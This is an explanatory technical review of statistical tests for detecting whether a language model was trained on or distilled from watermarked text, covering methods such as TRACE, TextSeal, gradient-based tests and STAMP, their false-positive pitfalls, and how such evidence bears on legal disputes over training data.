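In the benchmark experiments, longer windows strengthened detection, the reverse of the earlier finding. After 16 contaminated steps, 53% of predictions on ARC-Easy were green whether the green list depended on zero, one or two preceding tokens. But the number of tokens left after counting each combination of window and token once rose from 5,000 to 28,000 and then 47,000, so the p-value fell from about $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-26}$ and $10^{-39}$. The findings differ because a small benchmark that the owner has in full contains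 few distinct windows to score, while an owner who has to rely on newly generated text has too few windows that recur.

Reading mode also loses power when the suspect model divides words into tokens differently from the model that wrote the marked text. The green lists consist of tokens, so the owner can score only tokens that occur in both vocabularies, and the loss is greater with longer windows.

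### Scoring only the uncertain words

A benchmark or dataset owner with text-only access needs more evidence from each generated token. *Leave No TRACE* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gets it by scoring only positions where the choice of word was uncertain. Its method, TRACE, uses a language model to rewrite a dataset with Google's SynthID-Text watermark. The key and the window of preceding tokens give each possible next token a series of random bits. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model and runs a knockout tournament, using one bit per round, in which a candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0. Averaged over keys, the winner has the same distribution as an ordinary draw from the model, so the watermark doesn't favour any word in general.

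To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the dataset's questions and collects about 100,000 tokens of answers. A separate model estimates the entropy at each position,

$$H=-\sum_v q(v)\log q(v),$$

where $q(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ coming next. Entropy is low when one word is nearly certain and high when many are plausible. TRACE keeps the 40% of tokens with the highest entropy and averages their bits, giving more weight to the earlier rounds. For an innocent model the expected average is one half. If there are $n$ tokens and the weighted bits are worth $d_{\text{eff}}$ equally weighted ones, the score is

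$$Z=\left(\text{average}-\tfrac12\right)\sqrt{4\,d_{\text{eff}}\,n},$$

and a standard normal distribution gives the p-value.

The main results cover three models and four question-and-answer datasets. Of the twelve p-values, ten were below $10^{-8}$, the smallest being $2\times10^{-172}$. The other two were 0.03 and 0.05, both for Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. The paper calls all twelve significant, but these two are too weak to support a serious accusation. TRACE also did less well in Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang's comparison.

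### A strong mark is easier to filter out

Raising $\delta$ makes a green-list mark easier for a model to learn, but also makes marked data look less like other data. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2025) studies this conflict with 30 participants who fine-tune one model together. Each participant trains on its own data and sends the resulting weight changes to a central server, which averages them.

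When two of the 30 participants used marked text, the test in reading mode gave p-values from about $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-24}$ for models of 160 and 410 million parameters. When the server also used an algorithm that discards unusual updates before averaging, all the p-values rose above 0.2, and the final model's loss increased by at most 0.34%.

The server's filter removed more of the marked updates when the watermark was stronger. At $\delta=1$, 22% of them passed the filter, and at $\delta=3$ only 1% did. Even at $\delta=1$, too few passed for the watermark to be detected, although the same watermark gave a p-value of $10^{-5}$ without the filter. A second watermark, designed to leave the distribution of the text unchanged, was almost indistinguishable from unmarked synthetic text but left no detectable trace in the model.

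This is evidence of a trade-off for the two watermarks tested, on small models. The server also had information that other developers lack, namely the share of participants that used marks and each participant's separate update. A company that trains on a mixed collection of web pages would first have to separate the pages by source to use the same filter.

### Detecting distillation in 2026

Much of the recent work is about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Here the owner is an AI company that already watermarks its model's text, so it doesn't have to rewrite any text to add a watermark.

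In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested distillation in reading mode. TextSeal builds on Aaronson and Kirchner's scheme, in which the key and the window give every token $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. The software chooses the token with the largest $R_v^{1/p_v}$, where $p_v$ is the probability the model assigns to that token. Averaged over keys, this selects each token with probability exactly $p_v$. The score for a token is $-\ln(1-R_v)$, and the total for $n$ independent tokens unconnected to the key follows a gamma distribution instead of a binomial one. TextSeal alternates between two keys so that the same question can get different answers.

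A 14-billion-parameter model used this watermark while writing solutions to mathematics problems, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on about 2,400 of those solutions. When the owner fed them to the smaller model in reading mode, the p-value was $2\times10^{-84}$. Giving more weight to uncertain positions lowered it to $4\times10^{-110}$. This weighting rule gave the best result of eight, but correcting for that choice would multiply the p-value by at most eight.

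A company rarely has this much access to a competitor's model. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) used the same teacher model, type of watermark and smaller model, but gave the tester only generated text and no copy of the training solutions. With a window of three tokens, the earlier counting test detected 1% of the distilled models at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Their own test compares gradients instead of counting tokens. The owner asks its model about 500 questions using the real key, then repeats this with each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used in public. The test passes each set of answers, along with the suspect model's answers, to a small unmarked model called the probe. For each set, it calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which the probe's weights would have to move to make those answers more likely. The gradients mostly reflect the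 subject and format of the answers, so the test removes from them the 100 directions that account for most of the variation among 43 unmarked models. It then ranks the 1,000 keys by the cosine between each key's gradient and the suspect's.

This is a rank test like those for planted strings, so the p-value is valid on average over keys even if the gradients are a poor summary of the text. With 1,000 keys, the p-value can't go below 0.001. Preparing each key took about 27 minutes on a graphics processor, or 450 hours for all 1,000. Reaching a p-value of one in a million would take 450,000 hours, though the owner could reuse the results for every later suspect.

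Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 distilled models of 24 designs for each window length. Sander and colleagues introduced the counting test in 2024, and some of them also worked on the new test. This table gives the share of distilled models detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Window | Gradient test | Counting test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 79% | 29% |
| 2 tokens | 66% | 12% |
| 3 tokens | 45% | 1.3% |

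The new test is much more powerful under these conditions, but they are favourable because all the solutions used for training were marked. When 10% or less were marked, the gradient test did no better than chance with a window of three tokens, and about 75% had to be marked for it to detect nine models in ten at a false-positive rate of 1%. The test also depends on questions that resemble the training data. For models distilled on mathematics, detection at the same false-positive rate fell from 83% with questions from the same collection to 10% with a simpler set of maths problems and 4% with programming questions.

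Further training on unmarked reasoning text reduced detection to 1%, the false-positive rate. But reading mode with the original solutions detected 95% of the same models, so the watermark was still in the weights. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers instead of showing it text to imitate, the gradient test's detection rate stayed above 90%.

The false-positive rates of individual keys again differed from the average. Chang and colleagues tried all 1,000 keys on text from the 43 unmarked models at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. The median key had a rate of 4.3%, but the worst had rates between 23% and 26%. In a test of this size, chance alone would rarely push the worst key's rate above 13.5%.

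A developer can also train a model by having another model grade answers, without copying any of the grading model's text. According to *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the grading model's owner can put a mark into the grades so that a model trained on them picks up detectable habits in how it solves problems and presents its answers.

### Why no test is known to be the most powerful

The Neyman-Pearson lemma requires two distributions of the score, one for a model that wasn't trained on marked data and one for a model that was. The first follows from the random choice of key. The second is unknown, because it depends on how much marked text the developer used, what else was in the data, how long training lasted and what came afterwards.

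For an image file with Gaussian coefficients this was a minor problem, because the mark was equally strong in every coefficient and the correlation was the best score at any strength. The green-list count would have the same property if training raised the probability of a green token equally at every position. It doesn't. Suppose that the increase at position $i$ is $\varepsilon_i$, that the tokens are independent, and that $G_i$ is 1 for a green token and 0 otherwise. For small increases, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is approximately

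$$\frac{1}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}\sum_i\varepsilon_i\,(G_i-\gamma).$$

The best test therefore weights each position by how much training changed the model's prediction there. The owner can't know these weights, because they depend on the developer's training run, so each published test uses a guess. The 2024 test gives a weight of one to windows that occur in marked text and zero to all others. TRACE gives zero weight to the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy, while TextSeal uses the square root of a rescaled entropy. A bad guess makes the test less powerful, but the test stays calibrated as long as the weights don't depend on which tokens the key made green.

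An owner could make a better guess by fine-tuning an open model on the marked data and measuring where its predictions change. The gradient test does something similar in a single step, since the probe's gradients indicate how training on text marked with a particular key would begin to change a model. A test tuned this way may be close to the best against a developer who trains similarly, but there is no reason to expect its weights to be best against every other developer.

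A negative result is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on marked data, because nobody knows how far a given test is from the best possible one. For example, with a window of three tokens, the counting test missed nearly 99% of the distilled models at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the gradient test detected 45% of them from the same generated text.

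## Why innocent models fail tests that claim a low false-positive rate

A positive result is only as reliable as the calculation behind its p-value. For example, a test that counts green tokens estimates how many an innocent model should produce, using a formula that is correct only under certain assumptions. In several documented cases, an assumption failed and an innocent model got a p-value that looked like proof that it had trained on marked data.

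### Copying from the prompt

When Sander and colleagues can see only a model's text output, they test the model by asking it questions from the marked data. A model trained on that data is likely to repeat marked phrases in its answers, but an innocent model may repeat them too, because they are in the question. For example, if a marked instruction asks the model to repeat a sentence, the answer will contain the sentence's green tokens.

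Sander and colleagues measured this effect on a model they had fine-tuned only on unmarked instructions. They scored about a million tokens and counted each combination of window and token only once, which is the usual precaution in text detectors. The p-values from ten runs averaged below $10^{-30}$, when they should have averaged about 0.5.

With so many tokens, a little copying is enough to make an innocent model fail the test. If 25% of the vocabulary is green, a green share of about 25.5% over a million tokens gives a p-value of $10^{-30}$. If three quarters of the tokens copied from the questions are green, an innocent model would reach that share by copying only 1% of its output.

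The problem was milder in reading mode, where the average p-value was 0.053. Suppose a marked passage contains the sentence "The weather is nice" twice. When the model reaches the second "The weather is", it will probably predict "nice" because it has just read the same sentence. If "nice" is green after that window, the test counts the prediction as a sign of training.

The repair adds a second rule to the usual precaution:

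1. The test scores each combination of window and token only once.
2. It skips a token if the same window already occurred in the text that the model was reading. With text-only access this means the question, and in reading mode it means the earlier part of the passage.

The first rule matters because the key permanently fixes the colour of each combination, so a combination that occurs four times adds either four green tokens or none. If every combination occurred four times, the count's standard deviation would be twice what the formula assumes, and a test with a nominal false-positive rate of one in a million would have an actual rate of about 0.9%.

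Sander and colleagues justify the two rules with a proposition. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the scored combinations, and let $c_i$ be the text that the model had in front of it, apart from the window, when it produced the last token of $x_i$. If the combinations are all different and no $x_i$ occurs in $c_i$, then the number of green tokens from an innocent model satisfies

$$S\sim\text{Binomial}(N,\gamma).$$

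The proof treats the hash function as ideal, so the key gives every window an independent random green list. An innocent model could learn about these lists only from the text in its context, and the second condition excludes the combinations it could have copied from there. Each remaining combination is green with probability $\gamma$. Because the combinations are all different, their colours are independent, and the number of green ones follows a binomial distribution. A count that is extremely unlikely under this distribution is therefore evidence that the model is not innocent.

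With both rules in place, the average p-value for the innocent model rose to 0.42 with text-only access and 0.46 in reading mode. Longer runs also gave averages slightly below 0.5. Sander and colleagues suspect that phrases shorter than the window still create some dependence between the scores.

An auditor can also avoid copying by keeping marked text out of the prompt. The word-pair test of Huang and colleagues does this by asking the model for a question with the same neutral prompt every time. Without marked text in the prompt, however, the model's output may show less of what it learned from the marked data.

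### Text chosen for its green tokens

An auditor can follow both rules and still accuse an innocent model, because the marked text may carry information about the green lists in another way. With the ordinary green-list watermark, the software chooses each token before it looks up the green list for the next position, so the preceding words carry no information about which tokens will be green there.

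WaterMax, a watermark from 2024, has the language model write several drafts of the next few words without favouring green tokens, then keeps the draft that contains the most of them. The appeal is that every draft is ordinary model output. If half the vocabulary is green, the best of four independent four-token drafts has about three green tokens on average instead of two.

Suppose one draft describes a soup as "hot and salty" and another as "warm and salty", and "salty" is green after "hot and" but not after "warm and". If the drafts are otherwise equal, WaterMax keeps the first. An innocent model that is later given "The soup was hot and" may well predict "salty", since that is a natural continuation. The prediction is green because WaterMax chose "hot and" partly for the word that followed it.

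*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* tested this by rewriting 300 passages from Dickens and running the reading-mode test on about 100,000 marked tokens. The innocent model's p-value was $10^{-6}$ for WaterMax, 0.93 for the ordinary green-list watermark, and 0.76 for a version of the green-list watermark that used beam search, which extends several partial sentences at once and keeps the most promising ones. If all 100,000 tokens counted and half the vocabulary was green, the WaterMax p-value corresponds to about 50.75% of tokens being green.

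The study concludes that WaterMax is unsuitable for testing whether a model trained on marked text. Its beam search result also calls for some caution because beam search, like WaterMax, keeps or drops earlier words depending on what follows them. The version tested preferred continuations that the watermark favoured, so it could have a weaker form of the same bias. With 100,000 scored tokens, a p-value of 0.76 is still compatible with a green share of up to about 50.15%. In a test on a million tokens, that share would raise the false-positive rate from a nominal one in a million to nearly 4%.

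### One set of keys for a thousand records

STAMP scores whole texts instead of green tokens. A language model rewrites every record in a dataset several times, using a green-list watermark with a different key for each version. The dataset's owner publishes one version and keeps the others private.

To test a model, the owner measures its perplexity on every version. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it is low for text that the model predicts well. If record $i$ has the published version $x_i$ and the private versions $x'_{i1},\dots,x'_{im}$, the owner calculates

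$$d_i=\text{PPL}(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{PPL}(x'_{ij}).$$

A negative difference means that the model predicts the published version better. A one-sided t-test then asks whether the average difference $\bar d$ over $n$ records is negative, using

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt n},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences.

Comparing two rephrasings made with different keys avoids a problem with an earlier method, which compared human originals with machine rephrasings. Language models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text whether or not they trained on it. In *STAMP Your Content*, a simple classifier based on word counts separated originals from rephrasings with an AUC above 0.8 on four of five datasets, but the AUC was only 0.51 to 0.57 for two rephrasings with different keys.

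STAMP also has unusually high power. The researchers continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens, which included 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each question appeared once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the tokens. STAMP's p-values ranged from $7\times10^{-4}$ to $6.6\times10^{-6}$. Without watermarks in the rephrasings, they ranged from 0.02 to 0.0014. Before this training, the p-values for the same model were between 0.31 and 0.54, so the low values afterward were due to the training.

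STAMP's p-values overstate the evidence. Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of keys for each of two innocent models and counted how often STAMP flagged the model as trained on marked data. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the real rate on MMLU reached 15.8%. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and they used a smaller rephrasing model than the original study, so the error may have been different there.

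Huang and colleagues blame the shared keys. A model may happen to like the words that the published version's key favours, which lowers its perplexity on the whole published dataset. We can write each difference as $d_i=a+e_i$, where $a$ depends on the keys and $e_i$ varies between records. Over all possible keys, $a$ averages zero, but the owner draws the keys only once. The variance of the average difference is

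$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\operatorname{Var}(a)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(e)}{n},$$

and the t-test accounts only for the second term.

If the shared keys explain the whole error and the scores are roughly normal, then with 1,000 records the standard deviation of $a$ is about 4% of that of $e$, which is too small to notice in a single record. Yet a p-value of one in a million would occur in about one innocent case in 500. Adding records makes this worse, because they reduce only the second term. With 10,000 records, a nominal 5% test would give a false positive in about 35% of innocent cases.

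The shape of the perplexity distribution may also contribute to false positives. Perplexity can be very high for a few oddly worded questions. When the published version happens to contain few of them, both the average difference and its standard deviation are low, which gives a strongly negative $t$.

The original method clips the most extreme 5% of the differences to control such outliers, but clipping adds a bias of its own. Suppose a model's perplexity is 20 on most versions but 1,020 on one in fifty, and there are eight private versions. The difference is +1,000 when the published version has the high perplexity and −125 when one private version does. The negative differences are eight times as common, so the average is zero. Clipping reduces the differences of +1,000 to 125 but leaves those of −125 unchanged, so the average falls to about −17.5 and the innocent model seems to predict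 the published version better than the private ones.

In tests by Huang and colleagues, clipping moved the average difference from near zero to between −0.37 and −0.73. With clipping, the actual false-positive rate exceeded the nominal rate for every model and dataset they tried.

An owner could repair STAMP by choosing at random, separately for each record, which version to publish. For an innocent model, each version of a record is then equally likely to be the published one. The owner can simulate this random choice many times and recalculate $t$ each time. The p-value is how often $t$ is at least as low as the real value, and it is valid with or without clipping. *STAMP Your Content* already allows different keys for different records. If the owner instead makes one choice among six versions of the whole dataset, an exact p-value cannot be lower than 1/6.

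### What a check on a million texts can show

A tiny error in a test's formula may be harmless on a short text but make the test unreliable on much more data. Sander and colleagues found this with two older watermarks that replace words with synonyms. The tests assume that each synonym has a fixed frequency in natural text. On unmarked text, the p-value was 0.76 for 10 lines and 0.16 for 100, but $2.2\times10^{-7}$ for 500 and $8.8\times10^{-13}$ for 1,000.

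Researchers can look for such errors by running a detector on a lot of unmarked text. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a watermark that lets an organisation check a document without showing it to the company that holds the key. They ran their detector on a million unmarked web texts, and did the same with the detectors for two versions of the original green-list watermark, LeftHash and SelfHash. LeftHash chooses the green list from the one preceding token, while SelfHash uses four tokens, including the one being classified as green or red.

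| Nominal false-positive rate | Expected false positives | VOW | LeftHash | SelfHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 10,000 | 8,113 | 10,939 | 7,700 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 | 747 | 1,218 | 1,514 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 100 | 75 | 139 | 409 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 10 | 6 | 10 | 136 |

SelfHash looked conservative at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, but at a nominal rate of one in 100,000 it produced almost 14 times as many false positives as it should have. A good result at 1% therefore doesn't show that a test is reliable at much smaller rates.

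Even a million texts are barely enough to measure the false-positive rates at the bottom of the table. VOW's six false positives are compatible with a real rate of about 2 to 14 in a million. The check also covers only ordinary web text, and Dao and colleagues found that false-positive rates can be very different on code or parliamentary proceedings.

A text detector can pass such a check even if its key would be unsafe for testing a model. Suppose a key makes 50.05% of the tokens in ordinary English green instead of 50%. For texts of 715 tokens, a nominal false-positive rate of 1% becomes an actual rate of only 1.07%. For a test that scores a million tokens from a language model, a nominal rate of one in a million becomes an actual rate of about 87 in a million.

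In the rephrasing study, the researchers tried to avoid bad keys by testing 50 keys for each watermark and tokeniser on 100 short unmarked texts and keeping the key whose p-values were closest to uniform. They then checked the chosen keys on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents, which averaged 715 tokens. Selecting keys this way makes sense for a text detector, but the key is no longer a single random draw, so an exact random-key guarantee no longer applies as stated. By the union bound, picking one of 50 keys can raise the false-positive rate at most fiftyfold. The real increase is probably much smaller, because the selection favours keys with near-uniform p-values.

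### What a check on a few models can show

A million texts are easy to collect, but each innocent model takes a lot of compute to train, and with a fixed key it counts as only one trial. If five independent models all pass a test, the real false-positive rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. If all 43 of the unmarked models that Chang and colleagues had were to pass, that upper limit would be about 7%. Confirming a rate of one in a million would take about three million models. Even with small image classifiers that take six minutes each, training that many would take one machine 34 years.

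Real models are not independent either, since one unlucky key can affect several of them at once.

The calibration check in *STAMP Your Content* shows how easily results from a few models can mislead. It tested five innocent models on six datasets, and also tested the model trained on marked data on unseen records from the same datasets. None of the 36 p-values was below 0.07. If the trials had been independent and the real false-positive rate 15.8%, there would have been only about a 0.2% chance of no p-value falling below 0.05, so the result looks like good evidence of calibration.

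However, the models were all tested on text marked with the same few keys. If the same version of a dataset tended to be easier for them to predict, there were only about six independent trials, and the chance of no false positive would have been 36%. The check counted a few choices of keys as many observations, which is the same mistake as in the t-test.

Sander and colleagues checked a single innocent model, varying the text and the watermark. An average p-value near 0.5 is some evidence against large errors such as copying, but little evidence about how often very small p-values occur. If an error like STAMP's made the scores spread 1.64 times too widely, the average p-value would still be exactly 0.5. The standard deviation of the p-values would rise only from 0.29 to 0.36, which is too small a difference to detect reliably in ten runs.

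Testing many keys on one innocent model takes less work, and is how Huang and colleagues found STAMP's error. This estimates that model's false-positive rate over random keys. A thousand keys can easily expose a rate of 15.8%, but if none of them causes a false positive, the real rate could still be about 0.3%. The amount of work also depends on the method. For word pairs, the auditor can score the same replies with any number of new keys, but a test that gives the model marked text needs newly marked text for each key.

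### Which tests need a calibration check

Some tests don't depend on such checks because their false-positive rate follows directly from a random choice that the owner made.

| Test | What the stated false-positive rate depends on | Needs a calibration check? |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of a planted string among random alternatives | A uniform draw of the string | No |
| Word pairs | A uniform draw of the pairs | No |
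| z-score of a planted string | A normal distribution, even far into the tail | Yes, for very small p-values |
| Green tokens in a model's output or predictions | Unrelated green lists, and no information about them in the text that the model reads | Yes |
| STAMP's t-test | Independent differences that average zero for the keys in use | Yes |

A "no" in the table refers only to the statistics. Testing a few thousand random keys is still a sensible check for programming errors, and it takes almost no extra work when the replies stay the same.

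An owner can also make the other tests exact by ranking the real key among decoys, as in the gradient test. This would work even for WaterMax, because the bias would raise the decoys' scores as much as the real key's. But the auditor must repeat every step of the procedure with the decoys. If the auditor prompts a model with text marked by the real key and then scores the same answers with the decoys, copying from the prompt raises only the real key's score, and an innocent model can still fail.

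## What a rejected null hypothesis proves to a third party

Suppose the publisher tells a judge that the company trained its chatbot on the articles, and offers as evidence an exact test with a p-value of one in a million. Huang and colleagues define their null hypothesis as independence between the suspect model's output and the key, without reference to training. The p-value is therefore good evidence for a narrower claim, that the output depends on the key. Dependence on the key and training on the articles usually occur together, but either can occur without the other.

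| | The company trained on the publisher's articles | The company did not |
|---|---|---|
| The output depends on the key | The training data included marked articles | The mark reached the output another way |
| The output does not depend on the key | The company used unmarked copies, or the model did not learn the mark | The model has no connection with the articles |

Suppose a publisher adds marks to its whole archive in January 2026, and a company trains a model on a copy of the web from 2023. The model may know the articles well, but its training data can't depend on a key that didn't exist yet. A test with a false-positive rate of 1% will give a negative result for this model at least 99% of the time, as it would for a model that had never seen the articles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't protect data the owner has already released without marks, and they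 believe every existing dataset watermark has this limitation. The company could still present the negative result as proof of innocence, so a judge should ask when the publisher added the marks and when the company collected its data.

### How else a mark can reach a model

If a reader pastes a marked article into a forum, a company that trains on the forum will pick up the mark even if it excludes the publisher's website. Whether an accusation against the company is false depends on what the publisher alleged, because the company did train on the publisher's words but didn't take them from the publisher's site. Unmarked descriptions of a work can also mislead, because a model can learn from them what the work contains, as with Harry Potter's name. Zhang and colleagues mention authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence. ChatGPT could have learned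 to do that from Wikipedia pages and other writing about the books.

A model can also pick up the mark from another model, for example if a company trains on text from a chatbot whose developer had used the marked articles. When the mark belongs to an AI company, the text may pass through several parties before another company trains on it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses the Chinese AI firm SenseTime of buying conversations with Claude from data vendors and training on them, after intermediaries had logged the conversations while their customers used Claude. If such transcripts carried a watermark, a test could show that SenseTime's model had learned from Claude's text, but not who had asked Claude the questions.

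Some text that carries Claude's watermark is mostly human work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a communications team that uses Claude to tidy or translate its own press release could give it an AI signature. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive", partly for this reason. A developer that trains on recent web pages will probably collect some of this text without using Claude. Because tests become more sensitive as they score more tokens, a long enough test might reject the null hypothesis for almost every new model. Anthropic would then need to show that the trace was too strong to have come from ordinary web pages.

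In other cases the mark reaches the output without any training. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, and a reply that quotes a marked article will depend on the key even if the model's weights do not. Anthropic also reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as Kimi's. A test of that service for a watermark in Claude's text would have been run partly on replies that Claude wrote.

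Control experiments can exclude some of these explanations. If the weights are public, the auditor can run the model on a computer with no internet connection, which rules out web search and forwarding. A publisher with text-only access can put a new article online with a fresh key and ask the chatbot about it the next day. A model finished months ago can't have trained on that article, so replies that depend on the fresh key must come from looking the article up.

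Reposts are harder to exclude. The publisher could put two independent marks in each article, one in the visible text and one in the page's hidden code. People who quote an article copy only the visible text. If the model responds to the hidden mark, its training data probably included the page itself or a complete copy, perhaps from a web archive. If it responds only to the visible mark, the text may have come from reposts, or the developer may have removed the code when cleaning the data.

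Testing the suspect model alone cannot reliably rule out an intermediate model. The publisher can test the likely intermediary with the same key, but a positive result would only show that this route was possible. A hidden string is again more informative than a pattern of word choices, because a chatbot answering ordinary questions would rarely write the string for another model to learn.

### From a p-value to a probability

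The judge wants to know how likely the accusation is to be true, which a p-value alone can't tell her. Bayes' rule combines the evidence with a prior probability, meaning the probability before anyone ran the test:

$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\text{likelihood ratio}.$$

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the observed p-value is if the output depends on the key with how probable it is if the output does not. In the second case, every p-value between 0 and 1 is about equally likely, so the density is 1. In the first case, small p-values are more common, but nobody knows by how much. A simple model gives them the density $\xi p^{\xi-1}$, where $\xi$ is between 0 and 1 and a smaller $\xi$ means a stronger trace. The value of $\xi$ that most favours the owner is $-1/\ln p$, which gives a likelihood ratio of

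$$B(p)=\frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p}.$$

The following table shows the resulting probability that the output depends on the key.

| p-value | Likelihood ratio | Prior of 1 in 1,000 | Prior of 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 0.8% | 89% |
| 0.0001 | 399 | 29% | 99.8% |
| 0.000001 | 26,600 | 96% | 99.996% |

If the publisher had no reason to suspect this model, and only one model in a thousand had picked up the mark, a p-value of 0.01 would still be a coincidence more than 99% of the time. The publisher can raise the prior probability that the model picked up the mark with other evidence, such as server logs showing that the company's crawler downloaded the marked pages.

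These percentages don't yet account for the other routes. Suppose that, among models whose output depends on the key, one in ten got the mark through reposts and the rest got it from the publisher's own pages. With a prior of one in 1,000 and a p-value of one in a million, the probability that the company used the publisher's pages is $0.96\times0.9$, or about 87%. A much smaller p-value, such as the $10^{-84}$ in one distillation experiment, would raise this to at most 90%. To get above 90%, the publisher would need evidence about the route, for example from the hidden mark.

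### A hundred models and one key

Suppose that the publisher tests 100 innocent models, each at a false-positive rate of 0.01. It should expect one false accusation. If the errors were independent, the probability of at least one would be

$$1-0.99^{100}=63\%.$$

But the errors are unlikely to be independent. Every company that collects the publisher's public pages gets text marked with the same key, whereas a film studio can use a different key for each recipient. The models also resemble one another, because their developers train them on much of the same web text and sometimes on one another's output. A key that happens to match what the models have in common can therefore raise all their scores at once.

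The next table compares three cases with the same average false-positive rate. In the middle column, one key in ten flags each innocent model with probability 10%, while the other keys never flag one. In the last column, the models are so similar that they all pass or all fail.

| | Independent errors | One key, with 10% of keys bad | One key, identical models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected false accusations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
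| Chance of at least one | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.3% | 9.8% | 1% |

Using one key makes the publisher less likely to make any false accusation but much more likely to make several at once. Positive results against five companies may therefore be little stronger evidence than a positive result against one. If the five models are identical and each test gives a p-value of 0.01, the combined p-value is still 0.01, not the one in ten billion a judge would get by multiplying them.

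As in leak tracing, the publisher can divide its error budget. Here, accusing only at p-values of 0.0001 or less keeps the chance of any false accusation at or below 1%. The publisher can also mark different parts of its archive with independent keys and combine the results, so that one unlucky draw of a key matters less.

### Owners who choose after seeing the results

All these calculations assume that the owner drew the key before the company trained the model and then ran one planned test. A dishonest owner could instead collect the model's replies first and choose the key to match them. In the earlier word-pair example, 500 of the 10,000 candidate pairs were hits. If the owner chose all 250 key pairs from the hits, the formula would give an innocent model a p-value of about $10^{-357}$. The owner would then only have to produce a dataset with those marks and claim to have published it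 years ago.

Careless owners can also get false positives. A publisher that changes its key every month has 60 keys after five years. If it tests an innocent model with every key at a significance level of 0.01, and the results are independent, it will get at least one false positive about 45% of the time. Trying five prompts and four scoring thresholds on three versions of a chatbot also makes 60 tests. These tests overlap, so the chance of a false positive is usually lower, but it is still far above 1% if the publisher reports only the best result.

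The owner can rule out most of these choices by committing to the key and the procedure in advance:

1. Before releasing the marked data, the owner writes a file containing the key, a list of the marked records and the full test procedure, including the prompts, the number of queries, the scoring rule and the false-positive rate.
2. The owner adds a long random number to the file and runs it through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint.
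3. The owner publishes the fingerprint somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or a public timestamping service.
4. In court, the owner hands over the file. An independent expert recalculates the fingerprint, checks the date and runs the test exactly as written.

Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint, so the owner can't later change the key or the prompts. The random number keeps the fingerprint from revealing the key. Some marks made of look-alike letters have only about 268 million possible keys, and without the random number a computer could try them all against the fingerprint within minutes.

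Even with a timestamp, the owner could publish a hundred fingerprints and reveal only the most convenient one. The timestamp also shows when the key existed, but not that the owner drew it at random. In 2024, Jian Liu and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack on tests meant to identify stolen copies of an image classifier. A dishonest accuser alters pictures so that unrelated classifiers tend to misread them in the same way, then presents them as a secret mark. These pictures often work on models the accuser has never seen, so the accuser could timestamp them before the suspect model exists.

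A public register could close both gaps by accepting only one fingerprint per dataset and then combining it with a public random number drawn later, such as a lottery result. The owner would calculate the key by hashing the secret from the file together with that number. The owner couldn't control the key, and nobody else could calculate it without the secret.

### Extraction and inspection

An owner without a mark may be able to make the model reproduce a long passage. Zhang and colleagues treat this as another hypothesis test. If the owner tries a set of prompts $\mathcal P$, and each has a set $\mathcal U$ of about equally plausible continuations, then the false-positive rate is roughly at most

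$$\frac{|\mathcal P|}{|\mathcal U|}.$$

Suppose a passage has 50 tokens and four choices are plausible at each position. That gives about $1.3\times10^{30}$ possible continuations, so even after a million prompts the false positive rate is below $10^{-24}$. The estimate fails if the continuation is predictable, as with "5 6 7 8" after "1 2 3 4", or if the prompt contains the passage. Researchers therefore use long, unpredictable passages and short prompts. Zhang and colleagues say that earlier extraction studies that followed these rules reported no false positives.

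Unlike a watermark test, extraction works on old, unmarked copies, and a judge can compare the model's output with the original by eye. But models reproduce most of their training text too poorly for extraction to succeed, and a matching passage may still have come from a repost or a web search.

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court accepted an argument of this kind when it ruled for GEMA, a music rights society, after ChatGPT had reproduced German song lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court considered the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. This reasoning implies a very small false-positive rate, though the court didn't calculate one.

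A court can also order the company to open its training data for inspection. Unlike a watermark test, inspection can reveal unmarked copies and often where each copy came from. A case can depend on where a copy came from. In June 2025, US judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. No test of the model could have distinguished a pirated copy from a purchased one with the same text.

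Inspection usually requires a lawsuit, and it depends on data that the accused company controls. In the New York Times case, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in November 2024 that OpenAI engineers had erased some of their search results, apparently by accident. A mark can help the inspectors too, since searching for a nine-digit number is quick and identifies the exact article.

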